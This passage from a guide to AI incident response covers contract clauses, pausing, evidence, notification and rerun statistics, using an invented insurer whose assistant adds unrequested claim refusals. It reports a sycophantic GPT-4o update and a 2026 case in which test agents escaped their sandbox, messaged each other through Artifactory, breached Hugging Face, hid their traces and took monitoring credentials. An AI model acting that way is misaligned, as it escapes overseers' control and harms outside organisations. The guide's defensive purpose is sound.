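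Vendors will object to the cost of storage and the risk to privacy. If each summary's record took 50 kilobytes, a year of the insurer's claims would come to about 100 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Privacy is the stronger objection, because the logs may contain claimants' medical details and sit alongside other customers' records. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes GSA's June draft, which proposed "eyes off" handling, in which contractors' staff cannot see government data and the audit logs don't capture it. That protects the people in the files, but a vendor under such a rule could not read the ten faulty summaries.

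The insurer can keep the input and output text while the vendor keeps the version, settings and list of retrieved files, with both labelling each entry with the same request number. When a case arises, the review lead releases the text of the relevant summaries, with names removed if the fault still appears without them. The AI Act usually requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the insurer may want to keep them longer because people sometimes take months to dispute a refused claim.

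### Fixed versions and notice of changes

In a fixed-version agreement, the vendor promises to keep the same model available until an agreed date. Without one, the vendor may be unable to run the system that made the error. Vendors object that old versions occupy expensive computing capacity and may have security holes. An insurer can let the vendor make urgent security fixes without advance notice if it reports each one the same day. The insurer can also let the vendor move live work to a new version, provided the old one remains available for testing for a few months.

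GSA's June draft is a useful starting point for notice terms. It would have required contractors to give 30 days' written notice of a planned material change, and seven days' notice on identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails or made outputs less truthful. Before discontinuing a model, contractors would also have had to let agencies use its successor alongside the old model for a trial period. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) confirms that the final clause covers notice of model changes, but the final periods may differ from the draft's.

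The Commission asks for less here. A supplier must update its documentation at least when it makes a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. If an update caused the refusals by making the insurer's assistant follow instructions more closely, the vendor could have believed in good faith that the update fell outside this definition. The insurer's contract should therefore require notice of any change to the model, the vendor's hidden instructions, the filters or the retrieval method, whatever effect the vendor expects.

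A vendor that rents its model from another company can also object that it can't promise what it doesn't control. Legal 500 notes that a GSA contractor may depend on its model provider for news of changes and security incidents, yet remains responsible to the government. GSA addresses this by making contractors pass certain duties down to their subcontractors. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors and so an interested party, called the June version of this arrangement unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may indeed have no contract with the vendor, but a vendor that has downloaded a model can keep its own copy, so it has less excuse for letting the version change. A vendor that rents its model can promise to forward any notice within a day or two and list the promises it could not obtain from the provider.

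### Help with reproduction, and someone to ask

Neither template sets a deadline for the vendor to reproduce an unexpected output, which means making the system produce the same kind of output again under known conditions. The closest EU term is an optional duty to provide the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output. The duty extends to source code and training data, which many vendors would refuse to hand over, and it doesn't require the vendor to run a test.

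A reproduction clause should set a deadline and a number of runs. In the invented case, the vendor reran one prompt 20 times. If every run had a 0.25% chance of producing a refusal, 20 runs would produce no refusals about 95% of the time. The vendor would need roughly 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A real fault may cluster in certain kinds of claim, so the review lead should choose which claims the vendor reruns. The review lead should also receive every output, including those that show no fault.

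The vendor will reasonably object that its engineers' time is expensive and that many supposed faults turn out to be the customer's mistakes. Under the EU audit terms, the public body pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds that the supplier broke the agreement. The supplier may not suspend its duties during a dispute over the fee. The insurer could similarly offer to pay for testing beyond a set number of hours, unless the vendor's part of the system turns out to be the cause.

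A named technical contact costs much less. Vendors dislike naming individuals because people leave or go on holiday, so the contract can give a job title and a deputy instead. The contact needs to be able to retrieve records and order a test, so an account manager who has to join the same support queue as the customer is little use.

### Access for an outside expert

The Commission's clauses give public buyers strong audit rights. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interview and open its premises, and the buyer may send an independent auditor. But the buyer may audit only once per calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification. If the insurer used its audit in January, it might have no right to another when the refusals appeared in March. The auditor also checks whether the supplier complies with the clauses, and a system can behave unexpectedly even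 when the supplier does comply. The insurer should make a serious unexplained output a separate ground for access.

Vendors usually object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. GSA's June draft let contractors withhold source code, trade secrets and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. An investigator can often accept that, because version records, settings and repeated tests are more useful for tracing an odd sentence in a summary. The vendor's hidden instructions are harder to leave out because they may be the cause, though they may also be commercially valuable. An outside expert can read them at the vendor's offices under a confidentiality agreement and tell the insurer only whether they contributed. The vendor may reasonably reject an expert who works for a competitor. Some contracts also make an expert's finding binding, but that is a way of settling a dispute,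 so the parties should agree on it separately.

### The right to warn others

In 2009 the US Congress passed a law that offered hospitals payments for adopting electronic health record software, and large numbers of them then bought it. That year Ross Koppel and David Kreda described the vendors' "hold harmless" clauses in the Journal of the American Medical Association. These clauses made hospitals and their clinicians liable for harm to patients even when faulty software had contributed to it. The vendors reasoned that clinicians are trained professionals who should catch the software's errors.

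Vendors also restricted what hospitals could disclose. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, warned in 2011 that such terms discouraged people from sharing information about safety risks. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts covering six large vendors and found that all but one let the vendor keep potentially large amounts of information from the public. A hospital that found a dangerous screen could therefore hesitate to send a picture of it to another hospital using the same product. Eleven contracts are a small sample, and they don't show how many patients were harmed because of these restrictions.

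In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, under which a developer that wants federal certification for its health software may not restrict communication about matters such as the software's usability, its security and users' experience of it. The federal rule implementing this, published in 2020, gave its strongest protection to certain reports, including reports of safety hazards to government agencies. Developers could still restrict communication about some things, such as parts of the software that users do not see. These provisions did not change the liability clauses.

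AI vendors can use the same reasoning. If their terms require the customer to check every output, the insurer's clerks are in the same position as the clinicians. The insurer may accept that duty because it employs people to check claims, but it shouldn't also agree to stay silent about faults those people find.

The EU clauses let a public buyer publish the conclusions of its audit. A private customer may have to accept narrower rights, because the vendor will fear losing business over a mistaken accusation and that details of a fault might help attackers. The insurer can give the vendor a short period to correct errors in a warning and remove trade secrets before the insurer sends it to other customers, or let the vendor send the warning itself by a fixed date. The vendor should not be able to veto the warning, and the waiting period should not apply to reports to regulators, since some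 have legal deadlines.

### What Article 25 of the EU AI Act adds

Article 25 makes some of these terms compulsory, although mostly between other companies. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for it must have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that release their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms.

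This duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Even then the insurer may gain little, because the duty would improve its vendor's access to the model supplier's records without giving the vendor's customers a right to see them. A claims assistant also may not be high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance and does not mention claims. If the insurer began using the assistant to price life cover, the insurer could itself become the provider under another part of Article 25. The original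 provider would then have to cooperate and give the insurer information and technical access, unless that provider had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The insurer should check the vendor's standard terms for this restriction.

### The clauses the insurer needs

The periods below are proposals for the invented case. Only the 30 days comes from a public template, GSA's June draft.

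| Clause | What the insurer asks for | What it can concede |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The vendor keeps technical records for 12 months and exports them within two working days | The insurer stores the text of the claims and summaries itself |
| Versions | 30 days' notice of any listed change; the old version stays available for tests for 90 days | Security fixes take effect at once, with notice the same day |
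| Reproduction | Within five working days, at least 1,200 runs on claims that the review lead selects | The insurer pays beyond 20 hours a year unless the vendor's part was the cause |
| Contact | An engineer and a deputy, identified by job title, who reply within one working day | Office hours only |
| Outside expert | Access after any serious unexplained output, in addition to a yearly audit | No competitors; the expert reads secret material on the vendor's premises |
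| Sharing | No consent needed to inform regulators or warn other customers | Ten working days for the vendor to comment before a warning to customers |
| Suppliers | Matching promises from the company that supplies the model | A written list of the promises the vendor could not obtain |

A large vendor may refuse most of these terms to a single mid-sized insurer. In that case, the insurer should put logs and notice of changes first, because nobody can recreate a deleted record. The two sides can still negotiate an expert's visit during a dispute.

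If the insurer has already bought on standard terms, it can still take several steps without the vendor's permission. It can store every input and output with the time and the model version, if the system displays it. It can search all 40,000 summaries a week for words such as "refuse" and "decline", which would find most of the additions faster than clerks checking samples. It can also keep a set of old claims, with personal details removed, and rerun them after each update it hears about. Some large model suppliers offer dated versions to any customer, so the insurer should ask whether its vendor can select one.

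The law may also require rights that the vendor's terms leave out. An insurer in the EU is usually subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. The Act requires the insurer's contracts with technology suppliers to include help during a technology incident, either free or at a price set beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include rights of access and audit. The vendor might argue that an unrequested recommendation is not an incident under the Act, but the insurer should check whether its contract meets these requirements before accepting that it has no right to ask.

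If the vendor still refuses, the review lead should request the records in writing and note the refusal in the finding. The chief risk officer can then close the case with the cause unknown and limit the assistant to claims that a clerk reads in full. The insurer can raise the missing clauses again at contract renewal.

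## The first hours: reporting, pausing, keeping evidence and notifying

The clerk at the invented insurer who finds an unrequested recommendation to refuse a claim can't tell whether it is a one-off, what caused it or whether anyone has acted on it. The duty manager and the in-house researcher don't know either, and they have to decide what to do that morning anyway. The work goes roughly in this order:

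1. The clerk reports the output and attaches an exact copy.
2. The duty manager rates its severity on the facts to hand.
3. The duty manager or the researcher decides whether to pause the assistant, fully or in part.
4. The review lead arranges for copies of the records before anyone repairs anything.
5. The insurer notifies the vendor, the affected claimants and any authority that the law names.

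In practice the steps overlap. Someone should call the vendor while a colleague copies files, because the vendor may be about to overwrite its own records. The only strict rule is that files must be copied before anything is repaired.

### Reporting and rating severity

The clerk's report should include the claim number, the time, the full text of the summary and a note of what the clerk did next. An exported copy of the summary is much better than a description, because "it told me to refuse" could describe several different sentences. The clerk doesn't need to explain the cause. The report should reach the duty manager and the review lead at the same time, so that one busy person can't dismiss it alone.

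Microsoft reasons that staff should feel safe raising a doubt early, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. This is right for reporting, and it means protecting people whose reports embarrass a colleague. It is less clearly right for stopping the system, which can be expensive. People can also handle only so many reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that somebody has to check every alert, and that this burden may grow as AI systems and their monitors multiply. A severity rating helps by showing which reports can wait.

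A first rating of the event can be based solely on how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, and how far it has spread.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Annoyance or extra work | Loss of money or of a right | Death, serious injury or loss of a home or livelihood |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct it before anyone relies on it | The organisation can put it right once it finds the people affected | Nobody can undo it |
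| Spread | A few cases, all known | One team or one type of task | Many customers, or nobody knows how many |

The highest of the three ratings should count, because an irreversible harm could be missed if its rating were averaged with a low one for spread. A manager who doesn't know an answer should assume the worst plausible one and set a time to look again. These levels can only guide judgement. Microsoft gives the example of a wrong answer about medicine, which is more severe than an equally wrong answer to a trivia question.

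At the insurer, the harm is medium because a claimant could lose money the insurer owes them. Reversibility is also medium, because the insurer can reopen a refused claim but must first find it, and some claimants will have given up. The spread is high because every claims team uses the assistant and nobody knows when the recommendations began. The case therefore rates as high overall. Anyone with new facts may raise the rating, but only the review lead may lower it.

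### What happened to three early warnings

Decision-makers can still set aside a good report when other evidence points the other way. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of these results, despite the testers' unease.

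The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later described the launch as the wrong call, although the testers had not named sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't estimate how many good launches a stricter rule would have delayed. Even so, OpenAI weighed the evidence badly. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and users who enjoy agreement will rate a sycophantic model highly, so the favourable data did not show that the testers' worry was unfounded.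 OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

The second case had worse results. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the tests escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been using Artifactory, a service that supplied the test environments with software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report show that staff had seen parts of this activity weeks earlier.

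| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
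| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

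Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. One possible reason for the decision is that, in a test of hacking skill, signs of hacking look like signs that the test is working. If so, the staff needed a rule about how far an agent could go before somebody stopped the run, instead of relying on judgement made on call. On 5 July the responders did act, but they repaired the route the agents had used without establishing why the agents kept looking for one, and the agents then found another.

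OpenAI writes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it writes "could have". In the blog post, OpenAI admits a failure of judgement, whereas in the report it admits only that a better outcome was possible.

OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, provided it had counted as severe. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for. Better monitors also wouldn't have helped much on 27 June, because an alert did reach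 people that day and they let the run continue.

The University of Michigan's hospital did better with less technical evidence. It used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis within six hours, as Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains, and sends an alert when that chance passes a threshold. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, nurses reported that it was producing too many alerts. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, its committee on clinical AI had the alerts switched off.

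The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The increase therefore doesn't prove that switching off the alerts was good for patients. The study did not test accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the separate dispute about that.

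The hospital had two advantages over OpenAI. It already had a committee with the power to stop the alerts, and its nurses could still recognise sepsis without them. The people who reported the fault also had a reason to keep complaining, because it was wearing them out. A researcher who notices something odd in a test run has less reason to repeat a warning that someone senior has dismissed.

### One person can pause, another must restart

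At the insurer, the duty manager or the researcher can pause the assistant alone, but only the chief risk officer can restart it. The main argument for this rule is that pausing a healthy assistant loses the insurer some working hours, which it can count, whereas restarting a faulty one makes claimants lose money, and they may never learn why. A partial repair can also look convincing, as in OpenAI's restart on 7 July, two days after responders found the compromise.

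Organisations also seem to stop systems less often than they could. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked legal or institutional authority, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% probably overstates the problem, because systems that are stopped in time seldom make the news. The difference between the types of case is more useful. A claims assistant belongs with the economic harms, so deciding who has the authority to stop it helps more than improving the technical means of stopping it.

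There are serious arguments against the rule. A pause can also hurt people, such as a claimant waiting for money to repair a roof when all claims stop for a fortnight. The researcher, who doesn't pay for the overtime, may pause too readily or use a pause to win an old argument with the claims department. The chief risk officer may be unreachable. A manager who knows that a pause is hard to reverse may also hesitate to order one, which is the opposite of what the rule is meant to achieve.

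The rule should address that last objection by requiring the chief risk officer, or the deputy, to review every pause within one working day and confirm, narrow or end it. If someone paused the wrong system by mistake, the deputy can lift the pause within the hour. The pause should not expire automatically, because then the assistant would restart whenever everyone was too busy to meet. The insurer should also record the reason for each pause and its cost, and discuss a run of false alarms with the person who ordered them, without punishing anyone for a single one.

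With those additions, the unequal rule is the better choice for the insurer. It would be wrong for a system whose sudden loss would endanger people, unless staff have practised working without it.

People who are allowed to stop something may still not do it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use. He died ten days later. An insurer that wants clerks and managers to use a pause should have them practise it with the real control on an ordinary day.

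### Partial measures

Many pauses can be partial. Besides removing recommendations or sending some claims to clerks, the insurer could hold each summary until a clerk has read it, or cut the assistant's connection to the fraud score. Microsoft aims to apply measures like these within the first hour, widens them over the next day as staff look for related cases, and makes lasting repairs later.

An organisation that wants to pause one type of work needs a way to separate it from the rest before trouble starts. Perez reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of getting round the models' safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method, then restored access in stages, finishing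 on 1 July.

It must also know every place where the system runs. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack was shut down. On 29 July it shut down another, little-used copy that it had since found. At the insurer, a second team may have connected the same assistant to its own mailbox months ago, and pausing the assistant in the first mailbox would not stop the summaries in the second.

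Most people think first of human checking, but it is only a partial measure and easy to overrate, because a clerk who reads hundreds of summaries a day, nearly all of them clean, will start to skim. The insurer can slip a few summaries with planted recommendations into the queue and count how many the clerks catch.

### The insurer's decision

The inputs to this calculation are invented. The clerks' 10 recommendations in 4,000 summaries suggest about 100 a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 48 to 184 if the sample was random.

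Suppose each recommendation causes an average of €800 of harm, and that during its partial pause the insurer holds every summary until a clerk has spent 90 seconds reading it. The reading takes 1,000 hours a week, the work of about 27 people, and at €30 an hour it costs €30,000 a week.

| Recommendations a week | Harm at €800 each | Harm minus cost of checking | Harm per recommendation at which checking breaks even |
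|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (low end) | €38,400 | €8,400 | €625 |
| 100 (best estimate) | €80,000 | €50,000 | €300 |
| 184 (high end) | €147,200 | €117,200 | €163 |

Even at the low end, the harm exceeds the cost of checking, but the margin is thin and disappears if the clerks catch fewer than 78% of the recommendations. At the best estimate, they would need to catch only 38%.

Stopping the assistant entirely would mean 6,700 hours a week of summarising by hand. At the same wage, that would cost about €200,000, which is more than even the high estimate of the harm. On these assumptions, the researcher is right that the insurer shouldn't carry on as before, and the manager is right that it shouldn't switch the assistant off.

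The assumption most likely to reverse the result is the €800 average, which depends on how often claims handlers follow the recommendation. If a wrongful refusal costs a claimant €4,000 and handlers wrongly refuse one claim in five after seeing the recommendation, the average is €800. If they wrongly refuse only one in twenty, the average is €200, the best estimate of weekly harm falls to €20,000, and checking everything costs more than it saves.

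Nobody at the insurer knows this rate on the first morning. The claims department can look up the ten files by lunchtime, but ten are too few to estimate it. Even if the true rate were one in five, there would be about an 11% chance that none of the ten claimants had been wrongly refused. A keyword search of the past month's summaries might find several hundred more cases, enough for a decent estimate within a day or two.

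The manager could object that this alarm may be false, like earlier ones. Suppose the insurer gets ten such alarms and nine turn out to be harmless. Spending a day checking each one would cost €60,000 in total. A real fault costs about €16,000 per working day, so the checking pays for itself if it brings the one real fault under control about four working days sooner. If only one alarm in a hundred were real, the same policy would be hard to justify, and the insurer would need a cheaper first response than reading everything.

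Given these figures, the duty manager should hold the summaries and start the checks that morning, then look at the rate again when the search results arrive. The search could later become a filter that sends only suspicious summaries to clerks, at a small fraction of the cost of checking them all. The filter would miss a recommendation in softer words, such as a remark that the loss "appears to fall outside the policy", so the insurer should compare its results with the clerks' before switching to it. Moving from full checking to the filter loosens the restriction, so it needs the chief risk officer's approval, as a restart does.

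The calculation treats harm as money that the insurer can add up. This is tolerable for delayed insurance payments, though a refusal may hurt some claimants in ways that a later payment does not repair. It would be a bad way to decide about a system that might injure someone.

### Keeping the evidence

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments on AI. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specifies what must be preserved when the system stops or when it may run again. The insurer therefore needs its own list. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish an event's technical context, such as how people used the system and what permissions it had, from its organisational context, such as who approved a change and which risks they had accepted. Investigators often forget the organisational context.

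| Record to copy | Quick fix that can destroy it |
|---|---|
| The faulty summaries and the complete text the model received | A clerk corrects the summary in the claim file |
| The model's version and settings | The vendor goes back to an earlier version |
| The insurer's instructions, with their editing history | An engineer deletes the line about flagging anything unusual |
| The old claim files that the assistant retrieved | Someone removes files containing "refuse" and rebuilds the search index |
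| The fraud score and other tool results at the time | The tool recalculates its scores overnight |
| Claim decisions and letters | A handler reverses a refusal without recording the first decision |
| Approvals, risk assessments and staff messages about the assistant | The email system deletes old messages on schedule |

A conscientious person might make any of the fixes in the right-hand column within the hour. Suppose the engineer deletes the instruction on Monday afternoon, the vendor installs an update that night, and the recommendations stop on Tuesday. The engineer will credit the deletion and the vendor will credit the update, or each may blame the other's part of the system for the original fault. If nobody kept the old instruction or the old version, no test can settle the dispute. OpenAI made a similar sequence of changes in response to the sycophancy update. It introduced a new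 system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old model on Monday. It still had both versions, so it could compare them afterwards, which a vendor's customer usually can't do by itself.

Stopping harm takes priority over keeping a tidy record, but the two rarely conflict if the insurer holds the assistant's summaries before they reach claims handlers. This protects claimants and changes nothing inside the assistant. The IT manager can then copy the records, note who made each copy and when, and calculate a checksum for every file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The IT manager should also suspend automatic deletion and ask the vendor in writing to keep the current version available. The copies will contain claimants' personal details, so only the review lead and people the lead names should be able to open them.

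Restarting the software can also erase whatever the system held in temporary memory. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt Artifactory, they cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, but they had first preserved the old service's storage. OpenAI later published messages dating back to May, probably with the help of that copy.

An AI agent that can change files may remove evidence. The Indian Express reports that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack found that agents had worked out how to hide traces of their actions. During the July activity, agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Organisations should therefore keep logs of an agent's actions where the agent cannot edit or delete them, and use separate credentials for that store. The insurer's risk is small until someone gives its claims assistant, which only writes summaries, permission to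 update claim files.

Authorities may also order a company to keep its records. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If a company waits for such an order, its systems may already have deleted records that they keep for only 30 days.

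### Whom to notify, and how fast

The insurer should first call the vendor's technical contact, within the hour if possible, and ask the vendor to change nothing until it has exported its records. The insurer should tell its chief risk officer and legal department the same morning. It should tell claimants who were wrongly refused as soon as it identifies them, because they can't wait until the cause is established to pay a builder.

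Some organisations also have legal duties. The EU AI Act covers providers and users of high-risk systems, as well as developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover only developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately on identifying a serious incident | 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
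| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice the same dates, because it concerns high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
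| SB 53 | A frontier developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A large frontier developer tells an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline runs from the day the provider became aware of the incident, so a long search for the cause doesn't extend it. The provider may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. If the organisation using the system has reason to think that even proper use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it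 to suspend the system and tell the provider and the authority, whether or not an incident has happened.

Article 73 also protects evidence by barring the provider from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. The article doesn't require it to wait for their permission. Retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears would be such a change, but holding back the output leaves the system as it was. The insurer's claims assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so the article may never apply to it, but a private contract could use the same rule.

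New York originally planned to define incidents by very large harms. It has since adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The two states now have different deadlines for reporting much the same events, and a developer that follows the shorter deadline will usually meet both.

The definitions leave large gaps. The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market, while OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model it never released. Article 55 may still cover part of the attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller role. California's SB 53 has a clause on models that deceive their developers, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill instead, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behaviour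 was deception that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress who wants a federal reporting duty, complained to reporters that companies still report such events voluntarily. That is broadly true at federal level, though SB 53 already makes reporting compulsory for some companies.

None of the five rules in the table sets a deadline for telling an outside organisation that an AI agent has entered its systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next day. But it was late in telling Australia about the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An affected organisation needs to know early so that it can change passwords and save its own logs, and it can do both before the suspicion is confirmed. A company whose AI agents can reach the internet should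 therefore tell the affected organisation as soon as it suspects the agents were involved, and say which details it has not yet confirmed.

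## Finding the cause

By the time the insurer in the invented case has copied its records and notified everyone it needs to, somebody will have a favourite explanation. The evidence will probably fit it, because ten odd sentences fit many explanations at once. Most of the work is therefore a search for results that would prove an explanation wrong:

1. Build a timeline of the faulty outputs and of every change to the system, using records instead of people's memories.
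2. List the rival explanations.
3. Find a test on which at least two of them predict different results, and write the predictions down.
4. Run the test under conditions as close as possible to those of the original event.
5. State what the result rules out, what it leaves open and how confident the reviewers are.

### The timeline and the rival explanations

The timeline needs one column for outputs and another for changes. For the outputs, the insurer can search all its stored summaries for recommendations to refuse. There are about 20 per working day, so if they began suddenly, the search should show the start to within a day or so. A sudden start would suggest a change somebody made that week, whereas a slow rise would suggest something that accumulates, such as a growing store of old claim files. For the changes, the review lead needs the editing history of the instructions, the vendor's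 list of releases, and the dates on which the claims department altered its forms or procedures. These records matter because people listing changes from memory tend to leave out the ones they thought were harmless.

If the recommendations began on a Tuesday and the vendor had installed an update on Monday night, the update is a good lead. But a busy organisation changes something most weeks, so almost any fault will come soon after some change.

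The list of explanations should include the ones that each party would rather leave out. Seven explanations cover most cases:

| Explanation | Test that separates it from the others | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model change | Run the same inputs on the old and new versions with everything else fixed | The vendor or model provider; the insurer only if it can select dated versions |
| Instructions | Remove one line at a time and rerun the affected claims | The insurer for its own instructions, the vendor for hidden ones |
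| Retrieved data | Rerun the affected claims without the old files, or with neutral ones in their place | The insurer if it controls the file store, otherwise the vendor |
| Connected tool | Replace the live fraud score with a fixed one, first high and then low | The insurer, or the tool's supplier |
| Serving fault (an error in the software or hardware that runs a finished model) | Send identical requests to each group of servers and compare the results | The company that runs the model |
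| User behaviour | Compare teams and clerks, then rerun the claims without anything the clerk typed | The insurer |
| Learned tendency of the model | Look for the behaviour with plain instructions, no files and no tools; then examine the training data and rewards | The in-house researcher for the first part, the model provider for the second |

The insurer can do much of this work alone, but it can hardly test for a serving fault. On 28 May 2026, Copilot, the coding assistant from the software-hosting company GitHub, returned unusually many errors for a little over two hours. According to GitHub's *Disruption with OpenAI Models* (2026), the errors came from one interface at an "upstream provider", and GitHub moved traffic to other models while the provider deployed a fix. GitHub did not explain why the interface failed. A customer can often find out which company's part failed, and work around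 it, without learning why.

### What clean reruns are worth

To judge the vendor's 20 clean reruns, call the chance that a single run produces the fault *p*, and assume that runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.25% and 20 runs, this comes to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

The number of runs that gives a 95% chance of at least one recurrence is

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

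At a rate of 0.25%, the formula gives 1,197 runs, which the proposed contract rounds to 1,200. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it in reverse, to conclude with 95% confidence after *n* clean runs that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

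| Clean runs | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.25% | Highest rate still plausible (rule of three) | That rate applied to 40,000 claims a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 15% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 78% | 3% | 1,200 |
| 400 | 37% | 0.75% | 300 |
| 1,200 | 5% | 0.25% | 100 |

The rule is approximate for small numbers (the exact limit after 20 runs is 14%), but the vendor's result is still compatible with anything from no faults to more than 5,000 a week.

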